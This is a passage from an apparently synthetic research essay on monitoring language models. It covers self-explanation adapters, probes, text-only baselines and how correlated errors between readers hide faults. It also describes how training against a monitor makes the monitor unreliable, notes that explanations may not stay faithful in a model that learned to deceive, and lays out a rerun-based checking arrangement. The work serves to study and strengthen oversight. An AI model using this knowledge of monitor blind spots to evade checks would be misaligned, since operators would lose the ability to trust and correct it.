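The explanation can follow the behaviour when it changes, and this seems to be because the two share computation. The researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, one layer and token at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the drift term. An activation that affects the answer therefore tends to affect the explanation too.

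In this case, explanations would track the model's behaviour less well if they came from a reader with separate weights. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on labels for the new behaviour, it explained that behaviour correctly in 78.5% of cases, about ten points less than when the model explained itself. But sharing weights also makes explanations poor at detecting some faults. If a corrupted activation changes the answer, the explanation is likely to describe the changed behaviour accurately without revealing the corruption. Guo and colleagues also leave open whether explanations would stay faithful in a model that had learned to deceive, and they see self-explanation as a complement to outside tools such as probes.

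### Keeping verdicts out of training

Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor unreliable. Baker and colleagues name this risk in the title of a 2025 paper, which Oldfield and colleagues cite. Developers can avoid the risk by keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training, but they then give up a direct way to correct the faults it finds.

For self-explanations, Li favours a closer connection. She proposes training a model's explanations and behaviour to match each other. A user could then tell the model to stop taking gender into account, and it would change its procedure accordingly. This might make models more predictable and easier to control. But if training has rewarded agreement between explanation and behaviour, agreement on cases like those in training is weak evidence of agreement on unfamiliar ones. To check such a model, an auditor would need another reader whose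 verdicts played no part in the training.

### Several unlike readers

Suppose two readers each miss 20% of the runs in which a hint changed the answer, and an operator investigates every run that either one flags. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of these runs. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. With a correlation of 1, the second reader catches no additional runs. A second reader also increases false alarms. If each reader independently flags 5% of the other runs by mistake, the operator has to investigate almost 10% of them.

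Readers can differ in their inputs, how they process them and the labels they were trained on. Two probes trained on the same layer with the same labels are likely to make many of the same mistakes. A probe and a text-only model differ more, but if both were trained on the same faulty labels, they may reproduce the same errors.

Average scores don't show how well two readers complement each other. On Qwen3-14B, Dietz and colleagues' adapter was right 94% of the time on training topics and 91% on new ones, while linear probes were right 88% and 81% of the time. How useful a probe would be as a second reader depends on how many of the adapter's misses it catches. A different kind of reader may also add little. For example, clues from activation-reading tools barely improved predictions made from the conversation alone.

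Some blind spots could affect every reader of a model's activations. The adapter by Dietz and colleagues was very bad at detecting statistics the target had made up, unless they had trained it on such cases. They suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. If so, there may be little in the activations for any probe or explainer to find, and a tool that looks the figure up in a published source would add more than another reader of the internals.

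Li warns that users may lose trust in a chatbot if its account of itself conflicts with a separate tool's. But such conflicts show an operator which cases to investigate.

### Checking a reader by intervention

Whatever separation designers choose, they need a way to establish the facts without the reader. They can remove a cue from the input and observe whether the target's answer changes, or change the activations while keeping the text the same and observe whether the reader's report changes to match. Each test also needs a text-only baseline trained on the same labels.

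Interventions can also be part of training. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report the activation of a particular neuron at a particular token, such as "hello". A model might learn to guess the activation from the word alone. If trainers set the neuron to different values while keeping the text the same, only a report that depends on the neuron can be right each time.

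A referee may also rely on interpretability tools. If a reader names a feature and the referee tests it by switching off the corresponding direction in a sparse autoencoder, the test can be no more reliable than the autoencoder. One known problem, listed by Barez and colleagues, is that the features of these autoencoders change with the random starting point of training. Patching requires fewer assumptions about what a direction means, but it can put the target into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Removing a hint from the prompt requires no interpretation of the activations. This test still uses the target, but it relies only on the target's answers, not on its explanations of them.

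Errors that a reader shares with its referee make the reader look more accurate than it is. Suppose the reader is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and the referee on 90%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of cases. If the referee errs only where the reader also errs, they agree on 90%. An operator who treats the referee's answers as the truth would estimate the reader's accuracy at 74% in the first case and 90% in the second, although it is 80% in both.

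### An arrangement for the hint example

For an operator who wants to know when hints change a model's answers, these results suggest the following arrangement:

1. The target answers with its ordinary weights, and no instruction mentions a monitor. The operator saves the exact tokens. Oldfield and colleagues found that replaying these tokens through the target worked almost as well for their monitors as the saved activations of the live run.
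2. An adapter switches on after the answer and estimates whether the hint changed it. Its verdict goes to the operator, and never into the conversation or the target's training.
3. The training labels come from runs of the same prompts without the hint. Several wordings of each story show which labels depend on small details.
4. A text-only model from another family learns from the same labels. It serves as the baseline, and as a second reader if it catches cases that the adapter misses. The answer margin provides a further check at almost no cost.
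5. The operator tests all the readers on stories and kinds of hint that they did not meet in training, and scores the rare or dangerous cases separately.
6. After every update of the target, the operator repeats the tests with new labels and retrains any reader that has become less accurate.

In use, the operator can check some verdicts by running the target again without the hint. These checks can cover the runs on which the readers disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree, since that is where their shared errors occur. Suppose the adapter and the text-only model disagree on 800 of 10,000 runs. The operator could check these 800 and a random 200 of the other 9,200. If 2% of the agreed verdicts were wrong, the random sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them. This would take 1,000 reruns, a tenth of the number needed to check everything.

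The adapter still depends partly on the target because it shares the target's weights and prompt. If an early layer processes a negation in the story incorrectly, both may go wrong. The text-only model may process the negation correctly, unless the wording misleads it too. A rerun without the hint avoids this problem because it records what the target does, whether or not the target processed the story correctly. But for influences that nobody has identified, the operator has to rely on the readers' accuracy in the tests, which may not carry over to cases unlike the ones tested.
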